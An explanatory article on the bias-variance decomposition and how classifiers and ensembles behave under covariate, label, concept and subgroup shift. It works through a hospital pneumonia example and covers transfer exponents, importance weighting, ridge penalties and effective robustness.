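# Bias, variance and ensembles: how classifiers hold up when the data distribution changes

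## What do bias, variance and distribution shift mean?

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into "spam" or "not spam", or chest X-rays into "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A learning algorithm builds the rule from a training set, which contains inputs labelled with their correct classes. A different training set would have led to a somewhat different rule, so part of a classifier's error is systematic and part depends on which examples happened to be in the training set. Bias is the error of the average prediction over many training runs, and variance is how much the prediction for one input changes between runs. This bias is unrelated to social prejudice and to the constant term of a model, which engineers also call a bias.

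The usual theory assumes that a classifier will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on, but often it isn't. For example, a classifier that did well on held-out data from its home hospital (examples it never trained on) may do worse at another hospital, where the patients are older or the doctors define the disease differently. Any difference between the distribution of the training data and the distribution of the data in use is a distribution shift. One common way to make classifiers steadier is to train several and combine their predictions, which gives an ensemble. Whether an ensemble helps after a shift depends on which part of the error the shift has increased, so the parts need exact definitions.

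### The decomposition for squared error

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on its own past patients. The input x consists of a chest X-ray and a few measurements such as age and temperature, and the output f is a probability of pneumonia. For a given patient, let y be 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 if not. Usually x doesn't determine y, because some patients with the same x have pneumonia and others don't. Let p be the share who do, say 0.8.

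The squared error of the classifier on this patient is (y − f)². To see where it comes from, write y − f as (y − p) + (p − f), square it, and average over all patients with this x:

```
average of (y − f)²  =  average of (y − p)²  +  (p − f)²
```

The cross term vanishes because y averages to p. The term to the left of the plus sign is the noise, which equals p(1 − p), here 0.16. No classifier that uses only x can have a lower expected squared error.

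The output f still depends on the training run. Write f̄ for its average over many runs, split p − f into (p − f̄) + (f̄ − f), and repeat the same step. The cross term vanishes again, since f averages out to f̄:

```
expected squared error  =  p(1 − p)  +  (p − f̄)²      +  average of (f − f̄)²
                        =  noise     +  squared bias  +  variance
```

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, derived the decomposition this way, at a single input and averaging over all possible training sets of one fixed size. They call the squared term simply "bias", as many later authors do. The decomposition is an identity, so it holds for any learning algorithm.

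Suppose the hospital could collect its training data twice and train a neural network twice on each collection. For our patient the four networks give these probabilities:

| | First random seed | Second random seed |
|---|---|---|
| Training set A | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Training set B | 0.6 | 0.8 |

If these four networks are the whole population of runs, their average prediction is 0.6. The squared bias is then (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04, and the variance is 0.02. Adding the noise of 0.16 gives an expected squared error of 0.22. Averaging the four networks' individual expected errors gives the same figure.

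### Two sources of variance

The columns of the table differ because training a neural network involves chance even when the data stay fixed. The network starts from random weights and trains on the examples in a random order, and a number called the seed determines both. Seed variance is the variance that remains when the training examples are fixed, while sampling variance comes from which examples happen to be in the training set.

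Seed variance and sampling variance add up to the total variance. Within each row of the table, the networks differ from their row's average by 0.1, so the seed variance is 0.01. The row averages, 0.5 and 0.7, each differ from the overall average by 0.1, so the sampling variance is also 0.01, and the total is 0.02. Adlam, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences*, proved that a law of this kind holds for a family of error measures, including squared error.

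Most benchmarks come with only one training set, so a researcher can change the seed but can't draw fresh data, and has to use the row average in place of f̄. Adlam and colleagues showed that this raises the estimated bias and lowers the estimated variance by the same amount, which for squared error is exactly the sampling variance. A researcher with only training set A would compute a squared bias of 0.09, and one with only set B would compute 0.01. The mean of these is 0.05, while the true value is 0.04. (The result holds for the average over training sets, so a single set such as B can give an estimate that is too low.) A claim that a network has "low variance" therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the experimenter varied the seeds, the data or both.

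### The classical tradeoff

Classifiers differ a great deal in how much of their error comes from bias and how much from variance. Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of disease, log(p/(1 − p)) where p is the probability of disease, is a weighted sum of the measurements. It has few weights to estimate, and the estimates stabilize quickly as data are added, so its variance is low. But if the true relation isn't linear, no amount of data will correct the fit. Geman and colleagues give the example of loan applications, where a model of this type would be "too biased" if the relation weren't linear.

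Naive Bayes belongs near the same end. As Domingos and Pazzani describe it, naive Bayes scores a class by multiplying the class's overall frequency by the frequency, within that class, of each of the input's attribute values. This would be the best possible procedure if the attributes were independent within each class. But fever and a raised white-cell count are not independent among pneumonia patients, so naive Bayes counts much the same evidence twice in every training run.

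Deep decision trees are at the flexible end. They keep splitting the patients by yes-or-no questions until each leaf contains only a handful. One-nearest-neighbour is the extreme case. It copies the label of the most similar training patient, so the prediction may flip if that patient is replaced. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier takes a vote among the k most similar patients, and increasing k makes it less flexible. At the other extreme, when k equals the size of the training set, every new patient gets the same answer, so the classifier has hardly any variance and usually a great deal of bias.

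The bias of one-nearest-neighbour goes to zero as the training set grows without limit, under conditions that Geman and colleagues call reasonable. But with many input variables and a finite training set, even the nearest patient may not be very near. Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, therefore lists nearest-neighbour methods alongside naive Bayes as highly biased.

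According to the classical tradeoff, moving along this range reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Geman and colleagues wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". A model flexible enough to approximate many different relations has to rely on the data to choose among them, so it also fits the accidents of the particular sample. They expected a small network, say with one hidden unit, to have high bias, and a large one to risk high variance. The best choice would be somewhere in between, and would be more flexible when there was more data. They concluded that learning to solve hard perception problems from examples alone would need prohibitively large training sets, so designers would have to build in the right biases by hand.

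The decomposition holds whether or not variance rises when bias falls, so the tradeoff has to be checked empirically. Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, checked it on 30 small public datasets. He drew 100 resamples of each training set, grew a decision tree on each resample, and varied the maximum number of levels. Variance rose with depth in 26 of the datasets, and bias typically fell fast over the first few levels and then flattened out. But the lowest error came at a middle depth, as the textbook account predicts, in only 10 datasets. In 14 the best tree had no depth limit, and in 6 it had a single split. His nearest-neighbour results fit the expected tradeoff even less well. Going from 1 neighbour to 21 raised the bias by 4.9% on average and lowered the variance by only 0.8%.

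Domingos measured these quantities for right-or-wrong decisions, not squared error, and he assumed the noise to be zero, so some of what he counted as bias may have been noise. Even so, variance seems to be the more dependable half of the classical story: it mostly does rise with flexibility in these trees, while the middle optimum often fails to show up. (Very large neural networks have since given researchers stronger reasons to revise the tradeoff.)

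### Why right-or-wrong error is different

A doctor has to either treat the patient or not. The natural measure for decisions like this is 0-1 loss, which is 1 for the wrong class and 0 for the right one. Suppose the hospital's networks predict pneumonia whenever f exceeds one half. Then three of the four in the table predict it, and the one that gave 0.4 does not. Pneumonia is the best possible prediction for this patient and is wrong 20% of the time, while the opposite prediction is wrong 80% of the time. The expected error is therefore ¾ × 0.2 + ¼ × 0.8 = 0.35.

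Squared error depends on how far f is from p, whereas 0-1 loss depends only on whether the two are on the same side of one half. Friedman showed that the expected 0-1 error equals the unavoidable error plus |2p − 1| times the chance that a training run gives something other than the best answer. He treated the outputs as roughly bell-shaped around their average, f̄. Shrinking the variance then drives that chance towards zero if f̄ is on the correct side of one half, however inaccurate f̄ is as a probability, and towards one if f̄ is on the wrong side. This helps explain why naive Bayes, whose probabilities are often poor, can still classify well.

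How, then, should one split the 0.35 into bias and variance? Researchers have proposed at least half a dozen answers. Kohavi and Wolpert (1996), in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, wanted terms that simply add up, as they do for squared error, with a variance that could never be negative, a defect they found in earlier proposals. Let p_c be the true probability of class c for this input, and let q_c be the probability of predicting class c, averaged over training runs. Then:

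```
noise         =  ½ (1 − sum of p_c²)
squared bias  =  ½ × sum of (p_c − q_c)²
variance      =  ½ (1 − sum of q_c²)
```

For our patient, q is 0.75 for pneumonia and 0.25 for no pneumonia. The noise is 0.16, the squared bias is 0.0025 and the variance is 0.1875, which add up to 0.35. In *Making Early Predictions of the Accuracy of Machine Learning Applications* (2018), Smith, Caleb-Solly and colleagues chose these definitions because the variance is never negative and because they considered them the most widely used.

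Domingos objected that under this scheme a perfect decision-maker can have a bias. He is right, and the example shows it. A classifier that always said "pneumonia" for this patient could not be improved upon, yet its squared bias would be ½ × (0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.04. He started instead from what he called the main prediction: the answer with the smallest average loss relative to the answers of all the training runs. For squared error that is the mean. For 0-1 loss it is the most frequent class. Bias is then the loss of the main prediction measured against the best possible answer, so for a single input it is either 0 or 1. Variance is the share of runs that disagree with the main prediction. Noise is the error rate of the best possible answer. With two classes:

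```
expected error  =  c₁ × noise  +  bias  +  c₂ × variance

c₁ = 2 × (share of runs that give the best answer) − 1
c₂ = +1 if the main prediction is the best answer, −1 if it is not
```

For our patient, the noise is 0.2, c₁ is 0.5, the bias is 0 and the variance is 0.25, so the sum is again 0.35.

The minus sign in c₂ has no counterpart in squared error. A second patient certainly has pneumonia, but the X-ray looks clear, so most runs predict "no pneumonia" and the main prediction is wrong. With only two classes, any run that differs from the main prediction must then be right, so more variance means less error. The expected error is 1 minus the variance. If 10% of the runs differ, the classifier errs 90% of the time, and if 40% differ, it errs 60% of the time. With three or more classes the effect is weaker, because a run can differ from the main prediction and still be wrong.

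In Domingos's experiments with decision trees, this helpful variance typically cancelled much of the harm from variance elsewhere. He suggested that instability hurts a method less in classification than in predicting numbers, which may be why decision trees work as well as they do.

Neither scheme has become standard. Domingos's fits the idea of bias as the error of a central prediction, and it shows the sign change. Kohavi and Wolpert's terms can simply be added together, which makes them easier to chart. But for the same patient and the same four networks, the variance is 0.25 under Domingos's definition and 0.19 under Kohavi and Wolpert's, so figures from two studies can't be compared unless both used the same definitions.

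### Cross-entropy

Neural classifiers are usually trained on cross-entropy rather than either of these measures. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. Its expected value can also be split into noise, bias and variance, and Adlam and colleagues, building on work by Pfau, put this decomposition in a convenient form. It measures the mismatch between two probability distributions by their Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when they agree and grows as they become more different. Noise is the entropy of the true label given x, which measures how unpredictable the label is. Bias is the divergence between the true probabilities and a central prediction, and variance is the average divergence between that central prediction and the predictions of individual runs.

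The central prediction is calculated by averaging the logarithms of each class's probabilities over all runs, undoing the logarithm, and rescaling the results so that they sum to one. For the four networks in the table, this gives 0.61, while the plain average is 0.60. The gap widens when one run gives a probability close to 0 or 1. For example, two networks that output 0.5 and 0.001 have a plain average of 0.25 but a central prediction of about 0.03. Most ensembles average the probabilities themselves, so their output can differ from the central prediction.

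### Kinds of distribution shift

So far, the training patients and the new patient have come from the same hospital. Now a second hospital starts using the classifier. The averages above are still over training runs on the first hospital's data, but the errors are now measured on the second hospital's patients. Data from the first hospital are called in-distribution, and data from the second are called out-of-distribution.

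Covariate shift, as Adlam and colleagues define it, changes the distribution of the inputs x but not the distribution of the label y given x. For example, the second hospital might serve a retirement town. It would see many more 80-year-olds than the first hospital, but an 80-year-old with a given X-ray and temperature would be equally likely to have pneumonia at either one.

Label shift works the other way round. The classes change in frequency, while the inputs within each class look as they did before. Suppose the second hospital takes in patients during an outbreak, so that 30% of them have pneumonia where the first hospital saw 10%. A certain shadow on the X-ray is four times as common with the disease as without it, at both places. Bayes' theorem, which Friedman writes out for two classes, gives the probability of disease for a patient with that shadow:

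```
first hospital:   (0.1 × 4) / (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1)  =  0.31
second hospital:  (0.3 × 4) / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1)  =  0.63
```

The best answer has flipped from "no pneumonia" to "pneumonia", although the disease looks exactly the same on the film.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label. For example, the first hospital might record pneumonia whenever a radiologist sees it on the X-ray, while the second records it only after a laboratory test confirms an infection. Two identical patients can then get different labels. Label shift also changes the probability of disease given the X-ray, as the calculation shows, so it counts as concept shift under a broad definition. But the new class frequencies are enough to correct the old probabilities under label shift, whereas someone has to collect new labels if the second hospital defines pneumonia differently.

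Under subgroup shift, the proportions of groups in the population change while each group stays the same. Suppose the classifier errs on 5% of patients who can stand for their X-ray and on 25% of those whom staff have to X-ray in bed with a portable machine. If the first hospital X-rays 10% of its patients in bed, the overall error is 7%. If the second X-rays 60% in bed, the overall error is 17%, even though the error rate for each kind of patient is unchanged.

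In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) apply the decomposition to each group separately, using Domingos's definitions. They argue that the gap in error between groups comes mostly from noise and bias when the model is simple, and mostly from variance when it is a large image network, because such a network can fit its training data almost perfectly. Their argument about large networks is somewhat incomplete, because a perfect fit to the training set does not guarantee that the main prediction is right for a new patient, and Domingos defines bias by the main prediction.

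A real transfer between hospitals usually mixes these cases. The retirement town has older patients, more pneumonia and more people X-rayed in bed, and the overall error rate at the second hospital can't by itself show which of these differences caused the extra errors.

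## What happens to bias and variance when the test inputs change?

Training uses no data from the second hospital, so its patients don't affect the average prediction f̄ for a given x or how much predictions vary around it between training runs. Under a pure covariate shift, the true probability p for that x is also the same at both hospitals. The noise, bias and variance at x therefore stay the same, and only the share of patients with that x changes.

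Adlam and colleagues set up the overall error in a way that fits this. They take the expected loss at a single input and then average it over the test inputs, which may come from a different distribution than the training inputs. If q(x) is the share of test patients with input x, then for squared error:

```
test error  =  sum over x of  q(x) × [ noise(x) + squared bias(x) + variance(x) ]
```

Covariate shift changes the shares q(x) but does not change the terms in the bracket. If the average variance goes up after such a shift, it is because more of the test inputs fall where the classifier was already unstable, while its stability at each input stays the same.

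Concept shift does change the bracket. Suppose the second hospital's stricter definition of pneumonia lowers the probability for the patient in the earlier table from p = 0.8 to p′ = 0.5. A classifier that outputs 0.8 in every run has no bias or variance by the first hospital's labels, but at the second hospital its squared error exceeds the noise by (0.5 − 0.8)² = 0.09. More data from the first hospital or a more flexible model won't reduce this excess, because both only bring the prediction closer to 0.8.

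For a classifier that does have some bias, the squared error of the average prediction splits into three parts:

```
(p′ − f̄)²  =  (p − f̄)²  +  2(p − f̄)(p′ − p)  +  (p′ − p)²
```

The middle term can have either sign. The four networks in the table gave 0.6 on average, which happens to be nearer to 0.5 than to 0.8, so their expected error (excluding noise) falls from 0.06 to 0.03. If p′ had been 0.9, the error would have risen to 0.11. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) derives the same structure for a penalized linear model. Besides the usual bias and variance, the formula has a cross term, which the penalty can influence, and the squared difference between the old and new relations, which it can't.

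### An example with polynomials

The following example shows how much the weights can matter on their own. Suppose we fit a line, a quadratic and a cubic by least squares to 1,000 training examples. The training inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and y = x² plus noise with variance 1. The test inputs then move to [1, 2], while the relation between x and y stays the same.

The variance is easiest to calculate with orthonormal polynomials. These are polynomials φ₀, φ₁, φ₂ and so on, of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, whose squares each average 1 over the training interval and whose products with one another average 0. With t = 2x − 1, the first four are 1, √3·t, √5·(3t² − 1)/2 and √7·(5t³ − 3t)/2. Least squares estimates the coefficient of each with a variance of about 1/n, and the errors in different coefficients are uncorrelated, so for a polynomial of degree d:

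```
variance at x  ≈  (noise variance / n) × [ φ₀(x)² + φ₁(x)² + ... + φ_d(x)² ]
```

(The formula treats the training inputs as perfectly evenly spread. With 1,000 of them the correction is small.)

On [0, 1] each squared polynomial averages 1, so the average variance is the number of coefficients divided by n. The best line on this interval is x − 1/6, and its squared bias averages 1/180, or about 0.0056.

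On [1, 2] the squared polynomials average 1, 13, 241 and 5,629. The expected errors, excluding noise, come out as follows:

| | Squared bias, [0, 1] | Variance, [0, 1] | Total, [0, 1] | Squared bias, [1, 2] | Variance, [1, 2] | Total, [1, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.0056 | 0.0020 | 0.0076 | 1.34 | 0.014 | 1.35 |
| Quadratic | 0 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 0 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| Cubic | 0 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 | 0 | 5.88 | 5.88 |

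The cubic predicts better than the line before the shift and much worse after it, although the cubic itself does not change. Its variance at x = 2 was already about 29 before the shift, but no test input was near 2 then.

Simple models do not always extrapolate better. With 10,000 training examples, the cubic beats the line on both intervals, by 0.0004 to 0.0058 on [0, 1] and by 0.59 to 1.34 on [1, 2], because more data reduce the cubic's variance but not the line's bias. The cubic overtakes the line at 360 examples on the training interval and at about 4,400 on the shifted one, so the shift reverses the ranking for training sets between those sizes. The ranking also depends on the size of the shift. If the test inputs had moved only as far as [0.1, 1.1], the cubic would still have won with 1,000 examples, by 0.0067 to 0.011.

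The part of the target that the line cannot fit is exactly a multiple of φ₂, so the line's squared bias at any x is φ₂(x)²/180. The quadratic removes this bias but adds a variance of φ₂(x)²/n, so once n exceeds 180 it beats the line wherever the test inputs lie. The best model in this example depends jointly on the form of the model, the amount of data and the shift, so no ranking by flexibility alone is right in every case.

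The example also favors the quadratic and the cubic, because the true curve is the same polynomial on both intervals. If the curve bent differently beyond x = 1, both models would be biased there, and no training data from [0, 1] could reveal it.

### Why variance grows where training data are sparse

A polynomial's variance is high far from the data because a small error in a coefficient grows with distance. Many flexible methods are more local, and their variance is high there because they have fewer nearby training examples to rely on. One such method, a Nadaraya-Watson estimator, predicts the average label of all training examples within a distance h of x. If 10% of 1,000 training patients are within that distance, the method averages 100 labels, and its variance is a hundredth of the noise variance. If only 0.5% are, it averages 5 labels, and its variance is a fifth of the noise variance.

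In Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, this becomes a bound at each input. (It again excludes the noise.)

```
expected squared error at x  ≤  L² h^(2b)  +  C / (n × training mass within h of x)
```

The training mass is the probability that a training input falls in the window. The constant C depends on the noise and on how large the true function can get. The constants L and b describe how smooth the function is. Its values at two inputs a distance r apart differ by at most L·r^b, with b between 0 and 1. When b = 1 the function has a bounded slope, and a smaller b allows rougher functions.

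The first term comes from bias, since a wide window averages in patients who aren't much like x. The second comes from variance and from the chance that the window contains no training examples. A wider window in the sparse regions would lower the variance there but increase the bias.

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier always averages k labels, so its window automatically widens where data are sparse. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (Kpotufe and Martinet, 2018) gives a proof for this classifier in which the random error in the vote is about 1/√k everywhere, and the shift affects the error through the distance to the neighbours. With a fixed window, variance does grow where data are sparse. More generally, sparse data reduce accuracy, and the algorithm determines whether they do so by increasing variance or bias.

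The added error from covariate shift goes away with enough data, provided that training inputs sometimes land near the test input. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly (2026) explain in *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* that the shift slows the accumulation of training points near a test point, by an amount that depends on the training and test distributions. Eventually there are enough nearby points to narrow the window, which reduces the bias, while keeping the variance low. Their own theorem concerns ensembles.

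### Transfer exponents

Averaging the bound of Pathak and colleagues over the test inputs leaves a single quantity that depends on the shift:

```
ρ(h)  =  expected value, over test inputs x, of  1 / (training mass within h of x)
```

This is large when many test inputs fall where training inputs are rare. It also grows as the window shrinks, and the speed of that growth is what determines how fast a method can learn. Let g be the smallest exponent for which ρ(h) stays below a constant times h^(−g). The total error is then at most about h^(2b) + 1/(n·h^g). Setting the two terms equal gives a window of h = n^(−1/(2b+g)), and so:

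```
expected squared error  ≈  n^( −2b / (2b + g) )
```

Pathak and colleagues proved a matching lower bound for inputs on the unit interval. When g is at least 1, no method can guarantee a faster rate over all functions of smoothness b and all pairs of distributions with exponent g.

Without any shift, uniform inputs on the unit interval have g = 1, so with b = 1 the error falls as n^(−2/3). A shift with g = 2 slows this to n^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, 1,000 examples give an error of 0.01 without the shift and 0.032 with it, and it takes 10,000 examples to get back to 0.01. Uniform inputs with two variables and no shift also have g = 2, so the shift makes the problem about as hard as adding another input variable does.

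Kpotufe and Martinet had earlier defined a transfer exponent that compares the two distributions directly. Call it γ. It is the smallest number such that, around every test input x and for every radius r up to the diameter D of the input space:

```
training mass within r of x  ≥  constant × (r/D)^γ × (test mass within r of x)
```

When there is no shift, the exponent γ is 0 and g would be 1. γ is also 0 whenever the density ratio (the density of the test inputs divided by that of the training inputs) has an upper limit. It is positive if the training density drops to zero at some point where test inputs still occur. If the training inputs fill a cube and the test inputs lie on a flat slice through it, γ is 1, the difference in dimension. If the training and test inputs are swapped, γ is infinite, because the slice covers almost none of the cube. Many older measures of the distance between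 distributions are symmetric, so they give the same value in both cases.

For classification, Kpotufe and Martinet proved that the excess 0-1 error (the error above that of the best possible classifier) falls as n^(−b(m+1)/(2b+d+γ)) when all the training data come from before the shift. Here d is the dimension of the test inputs and m measures how rarely p is close to one half. This rate applies to the more regular of the two settings they study, in which the test inputs cover their range fairly evenly. The error falls faster when m is larger, because small errors in the estimated probability then seldom change the predicted class.

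Their result also implies that, with b = d = 1 and γ = 1, n labelled examples from the old distribution are about as useful as n^(3/4) from the new one, so 10,000 patients from the first hospital would be about as useful as 1,000 from the second. Collecting unlabelled X-rays at the second hospital wouldn't improve the rate, because the lower bound holds even for a learner that is given both input distributions.

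On the unit interval g is at most γ + 1, and in the worst case the two imply the same error, but they can imply different errors for a particular shift. Suppose the test inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the training inputs have density 3x², so that training inputs are very rare near 0. Then γ and g are both 2. With b = 1, the error predicted from γ is n^(−2/5), while the error guaranteed by using g is n^(−1/2). With 10,000 examples these are 0.025 and 0.01. They differ because γ depends on the worst point, here x = 0, while g depends on an average over the test inputs, few of which are that close to 0. Since covariate shift only reweights the inputs, the average seems the better summary.

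Both exponents are infinite in the polynomial example, where no training input falls inside the test interval. The quadratic still predicted fairly well because it relied on an assumption about the form of the curve. This is consistent with the theory, which allows for any sufficiently smooth function, and such a function can take any shape between 1 and 2.

*Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift* (2024) draws a similar contrast. It argues that local methods become unreliable when the density ratio at a new input is large compared with the number of examples per window, whereas methods with a fixed parametric form may be less affected, because the bound on their error is uniform over the range of inputs. The effect on a fixed form can still be large. The cubic has only four coefficients, but moving the test inputs from [0, 1] to [1, 2] multiplied its average variance by almost 1,500.

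Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, points out that both exponents are infinite when the inputs are unbounded, even for shifts that a method could handle. He replaces the mass in a window with the training density p(x) and considers the powers s for which the average of p(x)^(−s) over the test inputs is finite. If s* is the upper limit of those powers, the error falls roughly as n^(−s*) or n^(−2b/(2b+d)), whichever is slower.

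Suppose a measurement exceeds x with probability 1/x³ in training, for x above 1. Without a shift, s* is 3/4, so with b = d = 1 the usual rate of n^(−2/3) applies. If the measurement exceeds x with probability 1/x after the shift, s* drops to 1/4 and the rate slows to n^(−1/4). A milder shift that kept s* above 2/3 would not slow the rate. The theory applies only if the training density is fairly steady within small neighbourhoods, which excludes the normal distribution.

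### Importance weighting

If covariate shift only changes the weights of the inputs, a natural remedy is to reweight the training examples to match. The usual reference is Shimodaira (2000). Each training example gets a weight w(x), the ratio of the test density to the training density at its input, and the algorithm minimizes the weighted training error. For any fixed model, the expected value of the weighted average training error equals the test error.

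In a variant of the polynomial example, the training inputs are again 1,000 uniform draws from [0, 1], but the test inputs are uniform on [0.5, 1]. The weight is 2 on the upper half of the interval and 0 on the lower half, so the weighted fit discards about 500 examples.

| | Unweighted error | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|
| Line, n = 1,000 | 0.0056 + 0.0020 = 0.0076 | 0.0003 + 0.0040 = 0.0043 |
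| Line, n = 100 | 0.0056 + 0.0200 = 0.0256 | 0.0003 + 0.0400 = 0.0403 |
| Quadratic, n = 1,000 | 0 + 0.0030 = 0.0030 | 0 + 0.0060 = 0.0060 |

In each sum, the squared bias comes first and the variance second. Weighting lets the line fit the half of the curve that matters at test time, which removes most of its bias but doubles its variance. This reduces the line's total error when there are more than roughly 380 examples. Weighting never helps the quadratic, because it has no bias to remove.

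When the weights vary more gradually, the loss of data is less visible. A weighted average of labels with equal noise has a variance of (noise variance) × Σw²/(Σw)². It is therefore as noisy as a plain average of this many labels:

```
effective sample size  =  (Σw)² / Σw²
```

Suppose the first hospital has data on 1,000 patients, 10% of them over 80, and half of the second hospital's patients are over 80. The older patients get a weight of 5 and the others 0.56, which gives an effective sample size of 360. Pathak and colleagues use a cruder figure for their bound, n divided by the largest density ratio, which is 200 here. If some test inputs have no training inputs near them, as in the original polynomial example, the density ratio is infinite there and weighting can't help.

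In practice the weights must be estimated from data, which adds further error. For large models, the classical trade-off may not apply either. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *High-Dimensional Kernel Methods under Covariate Shift*, review earlier results that fit the table above. The unweighted fit is optimal when the model family contains the truth, but weights are still needed in some cases where it doesn't. They add that if a model is flexible enough to fit every training label exactly, each training error is zero, so weighting the errors doesn't change their total.

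Their own analysis concerns kernel ridge regression, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs and uses a penalty to keep the fitted function from varying too much. It assumes that the number of input variables grows in proportion to the number of examples. In this setting, weighting can reduce the variance and, when the penalty is close to zero, may add bias, which is the reverse of the classical trade-off. In the formula for the fitted function, each example's share of the penalty is divided by its weight, so weighting acts as regularisation that is stronger for examples unlike the test data. With a well-chosen penalty, the bias can still go to zero. The bias results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that weighting raises the bias in any given case.

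### When the best regularisation changes

Ridge regression is the usual way to trade bias for variance in a linear model. It adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the average squared training error, so a larger λ pulls the coefficients towards zero. Engineers choose the λ that performs best on data like the training data. If the best value changed under shift, the λ they chose would not be the best one for the shifted data.

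Sometimes it doesn't change. Patil and colleagues consider the case in which the true coefficients are random and have no preferred direction, so that no combination of inputs matters more than any other on average. With p inputs and n examples, the best penalty under any covariate shift is then

```
λ  =  (p / n) / (signal-to-noise ratio)
```

The formula for the best penalty doesn't include the test distribution, so the usual tuning also gives the best penalty after the shift. This assumes a signal with no preferred direction, which the paper acknowledges is generally unrealistic. There is a similar earlier result for random-feature models.

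When the true coefficients are fixed, the best penalty under covariate shift is still zero or positive if there are fewer inputs than examples, but it can be negative if there are more. A negative penalty can help because an over-parameterised linear model shrinks its coefficients even at λ = 0. The data cover only n of the p directions in which the inputs can vary, and the standard solution puts nothing in the others. If the test inputs vary mostly along the direction of the true coefficients, the shift puts a lot of weight on the error from this shrinkage, and removing some of that bias is worth the extra variance. Patil and colleagues give an exact condition for a negative penalty when the training inputs vary equally in all directions: the match between the test inputs and the signal has to exceed a threshold that rises with the noise.

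Under concept shift, the best penalty can be negative even with plenty of data. For example, with a single input of variance 1 and almost no noise, ridge regression estimates the true coefficient β as β/(1 + λ). If the effect of the input doubles after the shift, the best prediction uses 2β, which requires λ = −½. This negative penalty reduces the test error through the cross term in the concept-shift formula. If the effect halves instead, the best λ is 1, so this is useful only to someone who knows how the relation has changed.

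Patil and colleagues also tried this on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They predicted the digit as a number and removed some digits from the test set. The best λ was 1.03 with all digits present, 0.48 without the 4s, 0 without the 3s and 4s, and −0.48 without the 2s, 3s and 4s.

They also proved that the error never rises as data are added, whatever the shift, if the ridge penalty is the best one for the test distribution. But they leave open how to find that penalty from data when the signal has a preferred direction.

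### When only part of the input shifts

Real shifts seldom affect every part of the input equally. Suppose the pneumonia classifier adds a simple function of the patient's age to a complicated function of the X-ray. The second hospital's patients are much older, but their X-rays, taken by themselves, are only slightly unusual. The standard bound multiplies the whole training-distribution error by the largest density ratio for age and X-ray together, so it may be very pessimistic.

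Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, derived a sharper bound for models of this additive form. Let E be the total expected squared error on the training distribution, excluding noise, and let E_age be the part that comes from the age function. Let B be the largest density ratio for age and X-ray together, and B_xray the largest for the X-ray alone. Then:

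```
standard bound:  test error  ≤  B × E
sharper bound:   test error  ≤  2 × ( B × E_age  +  B_xray × E )
```

With B = 50, B_xray = 2, E = 0.01 and E_age = 0.0002, the standard bound is 0.5 and the sharper one is 0.06. In the sharper bound, the large ratio B multiplies only the error in the age function, which is small because a simple function is easy to estimate.

Age and X-ray are correlated, since older lungs look different, so the fit can attribute some of the effect of age to the X-ray, or the other way round, without losing accuracy on the training data. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore leave out of E_age any error that the X-ray alone predicts, because the X-ray function can compensate for it. They show that least squares learns the remaining part of the simple function at a rate that depends only weakly on how complicated the X-ray function is. If the X-ray determined the patient's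 age exactly, the two density ratios would be equal and the sharper bound would offer no improvement.

The theorem assumes that the true function is additive and that the model family contains it, and it does not cover concept shift. Simchowitz and colleagues also report experiments on synthetic tasks, computer vision benchmarks and imitation learning (training a system to copy demonstrated behaviour), in which deep networks were more robust to shifts in simple features than in complex ones. They judged a feature's complexity by how well the model generalized on data from the training distribution. These results go beyond the theorem, since a deep network need not be additive. They suggest considering which features have shifted and how complicated the model's use of them is, as well as the model's overall flexibility.

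## How is robustness to shift measured?

Nobody knows the exact density ratio between two real hospitals' data distributions, so the bounds above can't predict how well the classifier will work at the second hospital. Researchers instead test classifiers on labelled data from after the shift and compare the results with those on held-out data from before it. They make this comparison in several ways, which can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders.

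### Accuracy, drops and effective robustness

Suppose model A correctly classifies 90% of test patients at the first hospital and 75% at the second, while model B correctly classifies 80% and 70%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Out-of-distribution accuracy | 75% | 70% |
| Absolute drop | 15 points | 10 points |
| Relative drop | 17% | 12.5% |
| Accuracy that the reference curve predicts | 78% | 62% |
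| Effective robustness | −3 points | +8 points |

If the second hospital must choose between the two, it should probably choose A, which gets more of its patients right. But out-of-distribution accuracy doesn't show whether A copes well with the shift or was just the better classifier to begin with. The drop in accuracy can be small even when a classifier is useless. If two classes are equally common at both hospitals, a classifier that gives every patient the same answer scores 50% at both, so its drop is zero.

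Effective robustness is an attempt to separate the two. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, fit a curve β to a reference set of ordinary models. For each in-distribution accuracy, the curve gives the out-of-distribution accuracy that such models usually reach. Then:

```
effective robustness  =  out-of-distribution accuracy  −  β(in-distribution accuracy)
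```

In the example, ordinary models that score 90% before the shift usually score 78% after it, so A is 3 points worse than expected. Ordinary models that score 80% before the shift usually score 62% after it, so B is 8 points better than expected.

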